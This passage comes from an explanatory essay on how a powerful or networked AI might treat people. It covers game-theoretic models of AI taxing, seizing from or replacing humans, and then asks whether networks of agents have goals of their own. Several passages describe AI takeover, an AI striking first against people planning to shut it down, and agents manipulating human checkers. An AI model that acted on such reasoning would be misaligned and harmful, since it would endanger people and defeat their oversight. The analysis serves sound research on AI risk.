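In the second model, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. Each can take whatever it likes from the people there, but not from the other AIs. People can respond by moving some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less. An AI therefore has a reason to "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in a period when it takes everything, *T* what it gets in a period of skimming, and *s* what it gets in each period after people have left. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a tonne of zinc next period is worth δ tonnes to it now. Thompson shows that it will skim if

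δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is what the AI loses later by taking everything now, weighted by how patient it is, and the right-hand side is what it gains immediately. For example, if it can either take 60 once and then 10 each period after that, or skim 40 every period, it will skim as long as δ is at least 0.4.

This protection depends on people being able to leave for somewhere better. Workers and machinery can move, but a zinc deposit can't, and the AI that controls the deposit might bring in machines to mine it. The protection also depends on AIs continuing to compete for people's output. Separately owned AIs might do so, but copies of one model with a shared goal would have little reason to.

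Thompson's third model has a single AI and no escape. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output, because the ruler can take more from a productive country than from a ruined one. The AI chooses between taxing people and taking everything, and it taxes them under the same condition as before, with *T* as the tax.

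As an illustration, suppose people produce 100(1 − *t*) when they expect to lose a share *t* of it. If they expect to lose nothing, they produce 100, and if they expect to lose everything, they don't bother. The AI's tax in each period is

100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)

The AI's take is highest at *t* = 0.5, where people produce 50 and the AI takes 25. At a rate of 80 per cent it would get only 16, because people would produce only 20. But once people have produced 50, expecting to lose half, the AI could seize all of it. It would then get nothing later, because people would expect it to do the same again and would stop producing. A steady 25 is worth 25 ÷ (1 − δ) to the AI, which is more than 50 if δ is above 0.5. Thompson's condition gives the same threshold, with *S* = 50, *T* = 25 and *s* = 0.

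A patient AI in this position might even limit its own power. Thompson mentions fixed tax rates, a cap on its share, and fair procedures before it takes anything. If people feared a rate of 80 per cent, a believable promise to take only half would raise the AI's income from 16 to 25. But people would be left with only 25, compared with the 100 they would have if they were free.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan, but fast economic growth could make it less patient. If an automated economy can double every year, as Binder estimates, an AI that invests a tonne of zinc today will have the equivalent of two next year. A tonne next year is then worth only half a tonne now, so δ is 0.5, the point at which taxing and seizing are equally valuable in the illustration. An AI that expected a rival to displace it soon would be even less patient.

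Some AI safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the short term, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that already had power would have no reason to hold back. Both points seem right, so short-sightedness might make an AI less likely to take over but more destructive if it did.

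The third model also suits some networks better than others, because an encompassing interest requires something close to a single owner. If a thousand separate agents could all tax the same town, each would keep whatever extra it took and bear only a small part of the fall in the town's output. Together they might ruin the town, even if every one of them was patient.

A ruler of this kind has a reason to look after people only while they produce something. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if these raised their output enough. Torture would be wasteful if it made them less productive. But the model treats humanity as a single producer. Real populations include people too old or ill to work, and the AI's interest in output gives it no reason to feed them unless their relatives would otherwise work less.

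### Making the AI pay in advance

The fourth model removes the AI's interest in the future. The AI has one chance to take something from people, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims to the same zinc. People move first by choosing how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is hardly anything worth stealing, and the AI must either leave them alone or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later.

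Thompson based this on a study by the economist Peter Leeson of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Let *E* be the AI's gain from buying zinc, and *I* what it gets by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. Since the zinc arrives late, the AI discounts its gain by a factor β, and it pays if

β ≥ *I* ÷ *E*

If buying people's work is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 6, the AI will buy when β is at least 0.6. If it can get 9.5 elsewhere, β must be at least 0.95. So people are in a strong position only if the AI has no good alternative to their work.

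People also all have to avoid building up a surplus, because any surplus gives the AI something to steal. The game ends when they deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take its payment back. That might be realistic if it paid with medical knowledge, but less so if it paid with machinery. The AI in this model also can't threaten people into producing more, although human bandits and rulers have often done so.

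Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

- People can't impose credible sanctions.
- They can't escape to a rival.
- The AI is short-sighted.

The three conditions are probably not independent. An AI that became much stronger than everyone else would escape human punishment and outgrow its rivals at about the same time, and people would then have to depend on its patience. If the conditions were independent and each had a chance of one half, all three would hold one time in eight.

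An AI might also want nothing that people have and harm them only as a side effect, for instance by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and notes that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But their willingness to pay isn't enough unless they have something the AI wants. A self-sufficient AI may not want their money, and if it does want something of theirs, it may be able to take it. Paying could also teach an AI that it can profit by threatening to pollute.

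### When machines would use the land better

In the third model, the AI gets less after it has taken everything, because people stop producing. But it might then replace them with machines. Suppose machines would yield 40 per period from the land and energy people use. Taxing people brings in only 25, so the AI would do better to replace them.

Thompson's condition makes it easy to see how the protection disappears. With *S* = 50 and *T* = 25 as before, *s* is now what the machines produce in each period after the AI has removed people:

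| Output of machines on the same land | Patience needed for the AI to spare people |
|---|---|
| 0 | δ of at least 0.5 |
| 10 | δ of at least 0.63 |
| 20 | δ of at least 0.83 |
| 25 or more | No δ below 1 is enough |

If machines would yield more than 25 per period, a more patient AI has more to gain from removing people. With machines that yield 40, the AI gains 25 immediately by seizing everything instead of taxing, and 15 in every later period. These gains are worth 40 in total if δ is 0.5 and 160 if δ is 0.9, so the more patient AI would be willing to spend four times as much on removing people and building the machines.

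Thompson rules this out by assuming that the AI always gets more from taxing people than it would from what is left after taking everything. That is reasonable while machines depend on people to build and repair them. The underlying disagreement between Soares and Thompson is whether it will remain reasonable. Soares expects a capable AI to rearrange our atoms into better trading partners. In these terms, the machines' output would rise above 25, which Thompson's argument does not rule out.

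The AI could compare people with machines separately for each piece of land, rather than make one decision for the whole planet. It would probably take the best sites for power and industry first. People might last much longer in places where the AI would gain little from using machines. They would be poorer there, but the AI would also give up less by leaving them alone.

### Comparative advantage

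Thompson expects people to remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 tonnes of zinc in an hour, and a person can produce one design or one tonne. The AI gives up 10 designs for each tonne it mines and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI buys zinc from the person at 5 designs a tonne. A superintelligence might leave zinc to people and spend its own time on interstellar engineering.

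But the person also needs land to grow her food. Suppose she mines 8 tonnes in a day, and the land that feeds her could instead power an AI for one more hour, in which it could mine 10 tonnes. Comparative advantage still holds, so the AI gains more by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it gains even more by taking her land.

The theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses David Ricardo's example of England and Portugal, which can both gain if one specialises in cloth and the other in wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want an efficient division of labour, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them. Horses likewise could never refuse to trade with their owners. According to one reader, the United States had about 20 million horses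 in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. In a discussion of *Comparative Advantage and AI*, a commenter adds that someone with no leverage might be offered nothing better than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

Even if the AI respects people's property, it may not want to hire them, because it would have to explain the work, check it and wait for it. Another reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, which could be a bad deal even if the toddler works for free. An AI that can copy itself also has less need to save its time for the work it does best, though each new copy needs chips and electricity.

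*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues more hopefully that people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, so people should be able to specialise and trade, and are unlikely to lose their economic role as horses did. A reader replied that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not enough pay to eat, and the author agreed. The hopeful case therefore also depends on rising incomes creating demand for things people make. It is much less clear whether AIs would spend their income on such things than whether people would.

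Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts an upper limit on what people could earn. In his model, either a person or a computer can do any kind of work, so

work done = *L* + *Q* ÷ *a*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is computing power and *a* is the amount of computing power that replaces one unit of labour. If it costs $30 to run the computers that could do an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse can't earn more than $30 an hour. People keep a positive wage because computing power always has other uses. In their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, treat this as a formal version of the argument that an AI might find people worth keeping.

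Restrepo explains why computers will end up doing some of the work in every essential job, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest that people will keep some of these jobs to themselves. Computing power keeps growing while the supply of human labour hardly changes, so any essential job left entirely to people would eventually hold back the whole economy. People may still keep some non-essential jobs, such as live performance. Wages stay positive, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all computers together might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

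Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI could do all work, because a group of workers could always withdraw and produce things in the old way. The proof holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, the group has to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help supply more energy and usable land, and partly because people own the land. An AI that took the land would remove both the income from owning it and the option of withdrawing.

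### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. Grace is replying to people who dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, and mend cracks that people can't reach. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which is around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for about $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

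Stealing from an ant colony would get us some dirt and a few crumbs, but it wouldn't get our pipes cleaned. We don't hire ants to clean them because we can't tell the ants what we want or what we would offer in return, and they may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. A superintelligence could explain its terms to people, and people could remember what they had agreed to.

This is a good reply to the claim that weak creatures have nothing to offer. But the ants in Grace's examples are useful because they can do things that people can't, and she accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. A superintelligence might also learn to talk to ants, and some ants could stay useful longer than people do.

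The simplest deal she describes may last longest. If ants understood that leaving the kitchen would save their lives and earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain, and the ants wouldn't need any skills. People could similarly agree to leave a place that an AI wanted if it left them alone somewhere else. An indifferent AI would benefit from this if moving people took fewer resources than fighting them and it had little use for the place they moved to. But it would have a reason to keep the agreement only while it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by taking the new place.

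### People as a danger, as inventors and as specimens

The danger people pose can give an AI a reason either to spare them or to remove them. If people could do it serious damage in a fight and are willing to live in peace, it has a good reason to make a deal. If they plan to shut it down, it has a reason to strike first. An AI is probably most tempted to attack when it is strong enough to win but still weak enough to fear what people might do later. A much weaker AI would lose, and a much stronger one would gain little safety by attacking, though it might still want the land people occupy.

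As Soares argues, people could also build a rival AI, and that mostly gives an existing AI reason to control or remove them. It also makes Thompson's second model look less secure, because a rival would give people an alternative. Under the incentives that Salib and Goldstein describe, the rival could be an ordinary product update rather than a weapon, since companies replace their models whenever they have something better.

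Scientific interest gives an AI a reason to preserve something of humanity, but not necessarily to spare most people. It might need only a few thousand living subjects, and it might want to experiment on them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, think an AI is most likely just to kill us, but they can imagine it keeping records of people and selling a copy to distant aliens, who might then run digital humans for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that an AI might profit from humanity without keeping anyone alive, because it could sell the same information about people many times.

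## Whether a network can have motives of its own

Bargaining with an AI makes sense only if the AI wants something. Thompson's models and Bostrom's argument both assume a single agent with a goal. A network might have thousands of parts that pursue different goals, and owners who want something different still, so it isn't obvious that the network as a whole wants anything.

### Networks that wake up

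The idea that a network could itself become an agent is much older than language models. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".

He says much less about what a network would want. He reasons mostly by analogy with how people treat animals, and thinks human extinction is possible. But he also suggests that people regard competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human. If that is right, a mind gets its motives from the process that made it, and becoming conscious doesn't add any.

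Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, gives a more definite answer. He describes global society as a superorganism, a living system made up of people and their machines. Roads work like its blood vessels, police and courts like its immune system, and the internet is becoming its brain. Its overall goal is to keep its own organisation going, and its more specific goals come from what the public demands. In the abstract of a later article, given in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he expects this global brain to tackle every challenge that confronts the superorganism. The superorganism's challenges may differ from those of any particular person.

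The superorganism has a reason to look after people because it consists of them. Heylighen also expects it to leave them a lot of freedom, since no controller can supervise everything the parts of a complex system do. In his example, a hospital that hires a cleaning firm checks that the rooms are clean but lets the firm decide how to clean them. This is a good reason to expect freedom over methods, but the hospital can also replace the firm with another one, or with robots.

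In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests that the world's connected computers are passing through four stages: manufactured, autonomous, smart and conscious. He thought they were entering the third. He thinks a network as smart as a rat would look for energy, hoard resources, resist attempts to kill it and, most of all, want money. As evidence, he points to companies like Google, which build power plants where energy is cheap and attract investors and clever staff. But managers made those decisions because they wanted their companies to grow, so we would see the same things if the network had no goals.

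Kelly also notes that internet traffic has come to follow a power law, with very many small bursts and a few enormous ones, and takes this as a possible sign of autonomy. But earthquakes follow a power law too, and nobody attributes motives to them. A network could have billions of parts and behave in ways that surprise everyone, and still have no goal.

### A test for having a goal

A better sign of a goal is that a system reaches the same outcome by different routes when something disturbs it. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but a small wall in its path stops it. A dog that wants food on the other side of a fence will look for a way round. Heylighen uses a similar idea from William Powers, who explained behaviour as an organism's continuing attempt to bring what it perceives closer to a preferred state.

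A thermostat is the simplest case. Suppose someone opens a window and the room would cool by *D* degrees if the heating didn't respond. If the heater adds *G* degrees of warmth for every degree by which the room is too cold, the remaining error is

error = *D* ÷ (1 + *G*)

With *D* at 10 and *G* at 19, the room ends up only half a degree too cold. When *G* is large, the temperature depends mostly on the thermostat's setting and hardly at all on the window. But the thermostat can warm the room only by running the boiler, and if the boiler breaks, it has no other way to reach the set temperature. It has a goal in a very thin sense, and someone else chose the setting.

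A firm does much better on this test. If a retail chain's kettle supplier goes bankrupt, the chain buys kettles elsewhere. If wages rise, it installs self-service tills, and if a new law gets in the way, it may lobby against it. The chain can keep doing this for decades while all its staff change.

The test can also help identify the goal. Suppose the chain claims to put its customers first, and then its only local rival closes. If the chain raises prices until profit stops rising, and ignores complaints that don't affect sales, its goal is profit.

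A market is harder to classify. Heylighen argues that it is a control system without a controller. If a drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price rises, so farmers elsewhere plant more and merchants import wheat. Supply recovers by several routes, so the market passes the test for matching supply to demand.

The market fails the test for keeping people fed. If a town loses its main employer, people there can afford less food, so demand falls and some shops close. No price signal brings the food back, because supply and demand match again at a lower level. The market also doesn't protect its own goal as Bostrom expects an agent to. When a government taxes sugar, the market adjusts to the tax, and any resistance comes from the sugar companies. So the arguments about agents that seek power and resist correction apply much better to firms than to the markets they trade in.

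The internet passes the test for delivering messages, since it reroutes them when a cable breaks, but engineers designed it to do that.

### A group that overrules its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own, though perhaps a firm's goals are just those of the people in it. A small vote shows how a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

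Suppose three AI agents decide whether a retail chain should change its pricing rule. Each approves a change only if it is profitable and does not harm customers.

| | Is it profitable? | Is it harmless? | Approve the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on whether the change is profitable and whether it is harmless, and then applies its rule, it approves the change, although two of its three members would reject it. If the group votes on the change directly, it rejects the change, even though it accepts that the change is profitable and harmless and has a rule of approving such changes. To be consistent, the group has to go against the majority on at least one of the three questions.

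This needn't be rare. If each agent has an even chance of accepting each condition, and all these judgements are independent, a group that votes on the conditions will approve a quarter of all changes. Two of the three agents will oppose the change in three-eighths of the approved changes.

Large groups can have the problem almost all the time. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each condition. About 7,000 will accept that the change is profitable and about 7,000 that it is harmless, but only about 4,900 will accept both. The group will approve nearly every such change even though a narrow majority of its members oppose it. Copies of one model would probably agree much more often, so the gap would be smaller. Tomašev and colleagues also expect less misalignment within a group of copies.

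Agent B was the only one that expected harm to customers. When the group votes on the conditions, the other two outvote it. When the group votes on the change itself, B's worry about harm and C's doubt about profit are enough to block the change. The voting procedure could therefore leave customers better or worse off, even if every agent cares about them as much as before.

Making judgements isn't enough to give the group a motive. It would also have to act on those judgements and keep following them when circumstances change. Firms do this. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares firms with AI systems because both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect society. He asks whether people are always responsible for what such agents do, or whether the agents might bear some responsibility themselves.

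*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. A supporter of that account could say that the three agents made all the judgements and a person chose the voting rule, so there is no need to assume a further agent. That may be true, but predicting the group's decision would still require knowing both the members and the rule.

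### Patchwork AGI

A network might also be able to do things that none of its members can, like the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in December 2025. They think it is plausible partly because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialized models. Shared communication standards then let these models find one another and pass work along. The network will remain sparse if connecting them stays difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network's abilities could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards.

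The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a program that is better at assigning tasks. There might be no clear moment when the network becomes generally intelligent, and people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member can, over a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

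A network of AI agents could form what List and Pettit call a group agent, like an automated firm that acts as a unit. The agents could also trade with each other, with prices combining their decisions as they do in financial markets. A patchwork network could include both, with automated firms trading in a market.

People could have very different roles in such a network. Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work. They also describe a network that sets the objectives and coordinates the work by itself, hiring people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. They would still call this second case a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. A courier might photograph a building for it, and a chemist might check one reaction. Both might be well paid without learning what the work was for, and the network might need data only on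 their prices and reliability.

People could gradually go from directing the work to supplying it without anyone deciding this. Suppose a thousand agents each make a hundred important decisions a day. If one person can check two hundred a day, the owners need 500 checkers. With a million agents they need 500,000, and they will be tempted to check a small sample instead. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human checking may become unworkable at such volumes, and that a very capable system might manipulate the checkers.

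"Setting the objectives" could mean choosing the steps towards an aim that a person supplied, as the coordinating agent in an ordinary team already does. It could also mean having a final goal that no person supplied. That would be a much bigger change, and the goal would need another source.

### Assigned, aggregated and selected goals

A network's goal could come from an instruction, from the combined choices of many people or agents, or from competition that lets some agents multiply. We would expect the network to treat people differently depending on which of these its goal came from.

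| Source of the goal | Example | How the network would treat people |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A team of agents with a manager | Roughly as its instructions require |
| Aggregated | Agents that vote or trade | According to people's votes or money |
| Selected | Agents that multiply when they win resources | Well only if that wins resources |

Assigned goals are the easiest to find because someone has written them down. They may also be the most common for a while, because directed teams work well. Fortune (2025) reported on research in which a team of agents with a single coordinator did 80 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, while a team without a coordinator did 57 per cent better. Companies that see results like these have a good reason to keep a person or an agent in charge.

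A directed team can treat people worse than the model it is built from does. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. In one task, a project manager agent and several coding agents built a system for recommending news articles. Their business goal was to get as many views as possible, and their ethical goal was to limit misinformation. Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, reports that the teams consistently scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. The tasks forced a trade-off between the two, so the result doesn't mean that teams behave worse at everything. But the teams balanced the two goals differently from single agents, even though no one had given them a new goal.

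When a network's goals come from votes or prices, it serves people to the extent that they can vote or pay. Heylighen is optimistic because in his account the global brain's goals come from public demand. But market demand gives much more weight to a rich person's wishes than to a poor person's, as Negishi's weights show.

A network can also change what people demand. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes social media platforms that show people emotional material because it keeps them on the site. The platform learns from its users, who in turn learn from what it shows them. A thermostat that could turn its own dial might reach its target temperature by lowering the target. Similarly, a network that can influence people's wishes might satisfy them by making people want whatever is easiest to supply. People's choices would then still determine what the network did, but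 they would be much weaker evidence of what was good for people.

Schneider distinguishes between a "leashed" global brain, which some organisation controls, and an autonomous one that forms goals of its own. She worries that the services of competing companies will combine into larger systems that no company controls. One of her examples is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek and began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find instrumental goals nobody mentioned, but much weaker evidence that they form new final goals, since they were still trying to win the game they had been given.

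### Machines that make more machines

Selection could produce something like a goal without anyone choosing it. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks discussed the dangers of AI in terms of natural selection, focusing on the possibility that AIs are fitter than people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents an economic model in which people can end up with nothing even though the machines don't compete with them and work for firms that people own.

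Each firm in the model has one machine, which runs on electricity. Software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Suppose each machine produces 3 units in its lifetime. In an efficient economy it uses 1 unit to replace itself, and people get the other 2. Now suppose a small error in the code makes one machine produce 1.005 new machines and only 1.995 units of goods. Its descendants inherit the error, so they slowly become a larger share of all machines.

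If buyers could see exactly what the software does, they would pay less for the faulty machines, so firms would use them less and they would die out. But if buyers have only a noisy measure of a machine's output, they can hardly tell a very small error from chance. Ely and Szentes prove that, as the error gets smaller, the market's power to correct it shrinks much faster than the faulty machine's advantage in reproducing.

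A simplified version of their result makes the reason clearer. Let ε be the number of extra machines the error produces, and let *k* measure how accurately buyers can judge a machine. The net advantage of the faulty machine is then roughly

ε − *k*ε²

With *k* at 100 and the error ε at 0.005, the machine gains 0.5 per cent per generation from reproducing faster and loses 0.25 per cent because of the market, so it spreads. If ε were 0.02, it would gain 2 per cent and lose 4, and it would die out. Better monitoring raises *k*, but a machine with an error smaller than 1/*k* always spreads. In the full model, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

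The result shows one way something like Alexander's ascended economy could arise. It also gives a reason to doubt that people will be safe as long as they keep all the property. In this model, people own the firms and the electricity throughout, and no machine needs to know or care that they exist.

The model describes where the economy ends up, but how worrying that is in practice depends on how long it takes to get there. With a net advantage of 0.25 per cent, a faulty type of machine that starts as one in a million would need about 5,500 generations to become half of the total. That is about a century if a generation lasts a week, which would give people plenty of time to notice that they were getting less, but less than eight months if a generation lasts an hour.

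The model also assumes that only prices correct the errors. Real owners could inspect the software, and governments could ban machines that reproduce too much. People can also copy software exactly, which prevents many accidental errors. But variation won't disappear, because firms will keep changing their AIs on purpose and increasingly use AI to help build the next ones.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about similar selection. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win business from careful ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and taxes on agents that harm others. By the logic of Ely and Szentes, a certificate based on an imperfect test would still let very small faults through, though it could remove large ones. Tomašev and colleagues would also add human overseers and automatic halts, which don't depend on prices.

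Selection can also benefit people, as it would with the law-abiding AI companies that Arbel and colleagues propose. If agents win resources mainly by pleasing customers, people will be safe as long as they have money to spend and can tell when an agent is treating them badly.

### The case that there is nothing extra

The simplest view is that a network has no motives beyond those of its members and owners. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that the intelligence supposedly emerging from the internet is really millions of people who have uploaded their thoughts, pictures and links, mostly for nothing. Believing in a global brain, it warns, makes it easier not to pay them. The column is about social media, but the warning applies equally to AI agents. If a retail chain says that "the algorithm" raised the price of water after a flood, it may be hiding the fact that a manager told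 the algorithm to maximise profit.

It can also be hard to say which network has the motive. Schneider notes that one app can belong to several AI networks at once, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the internet as a whole has motives, but less so for a directed team, because its owner probably knows which systems belong to it.

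The vote and the machine economy both lead to results that most of the members or owners don't want, but that isn't enough to refute the sceptics. To have motives, the network would also have to steer towards those results when something got in the way. Drivers don't want traffic jams either, but a jam has no motives, and it doesn't adjust to keep delaying drivers if the police close the road.

One way to test whether a network has goals of its own would be to replace its members and owners one at a time. If a firm still pursued profit after all its managers, shareholders and AI agents had changed, and worked around anyone who tried to give it a different aim, we could reasonably say that the goal belonged to the firm. Many of today's agent teams would probably fail this test, because they will start work on whatever new instruction their owner gives them. Their goals come from their owner,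 so the owner is the right person to complain to.

A competitive market might be much harder to redirect, although it is less like a single mind. Persuading owners one by one would achieve little, even if most of them were kind, because gentler owners might lose business to the others. People would have to change which agents win resources, probably by law.

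## Whether a networked AI needs to represent people, and whether present ones do

Some software deals with people every day without any model of them. In spring 2011, someone in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains how the new copies became so expensive.

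Two sellers were using software to set their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Rising 27 per cent a day, the prices doubled about every three days. A book that started at $100 would take about 52 days to reach $23,698,655.93, the peak price on 18 April. Somebody then seems to have noticed, because profnath's price dropped to $106.23 the next day. Bordeebook's program used the same rule as before and lowered its price to $134.97.

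The multipliers reflected the sellers' ideas about buyers. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. He thinks bordeebook probably had no copy and may have relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, charging enough extra to buy the book elsewhere if someone ordered it. As far as he could tell, each program responded only to the other's price. If bordeebook had added just 0.1 per cent, the combined multiplier would have been slightly below 1, and both prices would have drifted down, whatever anyone thought the book was worth.

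The programs were also bad at selling books. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports that a week after the peak, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger seller offered a better one for $197.67. A program that learned from its own sales would probably have lowered its price much sooner. It is harder to say whether software could run a large part of the economy *well* without a model of people.

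### The good regulator theorem

The classic argument that it couldn't comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system whose state *S* varies, a regulator that responds with an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. The regulator does its job well if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

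H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*)

where p(*z*) is the probability of each outcome. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a bakery sells 50 loaves on a quiet day, 100 on a normal day and 200 on a busy day, and wants ten left over every evening. Baking 60, 110 and 210 loaves achieves this every day. Suppose that on busy days it sometimes bakes 230, which leaves 30 loaves. The outcome would be more predictable if it always baked the number that gives the more common result. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome for a given state of the system. If two actions lead to that outcome, it can drop one of them. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system.

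The bakery's rule is a list of three numbers that set how much to bake. It contains no information about who buys bread or why. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a rule can count as a model even if it gives the same action for every state. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition is far too permissive to provide evidence that agents need internal models.

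Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they consider these needlessly complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that their proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, as if the baker knew each morning exactly how many people would come. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly says that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

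Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader result by changing what counts as a model. If an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, updated as new information comes in. But the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent dealing well with people has any beliefs about them.

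Wentworth's own version is more useful for thinking about networks. His regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and later learns which task it has to do. He proves that the summary must contain the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given what the regulator has seen, under four conditions:

- The regulator has to make the best possible decisions.
- It must keep information from the first stage until the second.
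- Storing or passing on information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later tasks vary enough that any difference in those probabilities would change the best decision in at least one of them.

The components of a networked AI constantly pass each other summaries. Suppose a chatbot talks to a customer who wants a pushchair, is expecting twins and is worried about money. If the next component only ships orders, the chatbot can pass on "one double pushchair". If that component might also offer credit, settle a complaint or predict what the customer will need next year, the summary has to include more about her. So a network that deals with people in varied ways has a reason to pass on a rich model of them. If its components have narrow jobs, much of what one learns about people may never reach the others.

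### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a stronger argument. They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning something that can predict how likely each next state is after any given action. Their proof includes a way to recover this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent offers discounts, and each offer leads to a sale with probability *P*. We let it choose between two goals, either that at most *r* of the next 100 offers lead to a sale or that more than *r* do. A competent agent will choose whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If *P* is 0.3, it will choose more than *r* sales when *r* is 10 and at most *r* when *r* is 50. It will switch when *r* is about 30, and from that point we can work out *P* without looking inside the agent.

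The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Longest goal, in steps | Largest error if *P* = 0.3 | Largest error if *P* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
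| 11 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |

The agent in the bottom row must know quite accurately how often a common event happens, but the theorem allows it to treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. If one customer in a thousand had a dangerous reaction to a product, the agent might not know it. It would have to learn more about such reactions if it pursued longer goals or failed less often.

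Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. It only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is. A system that sets each day's price to maximise that day's profit is fairly close to such an agent. It could find the best price without learning whether high prices would drive customers away next year.

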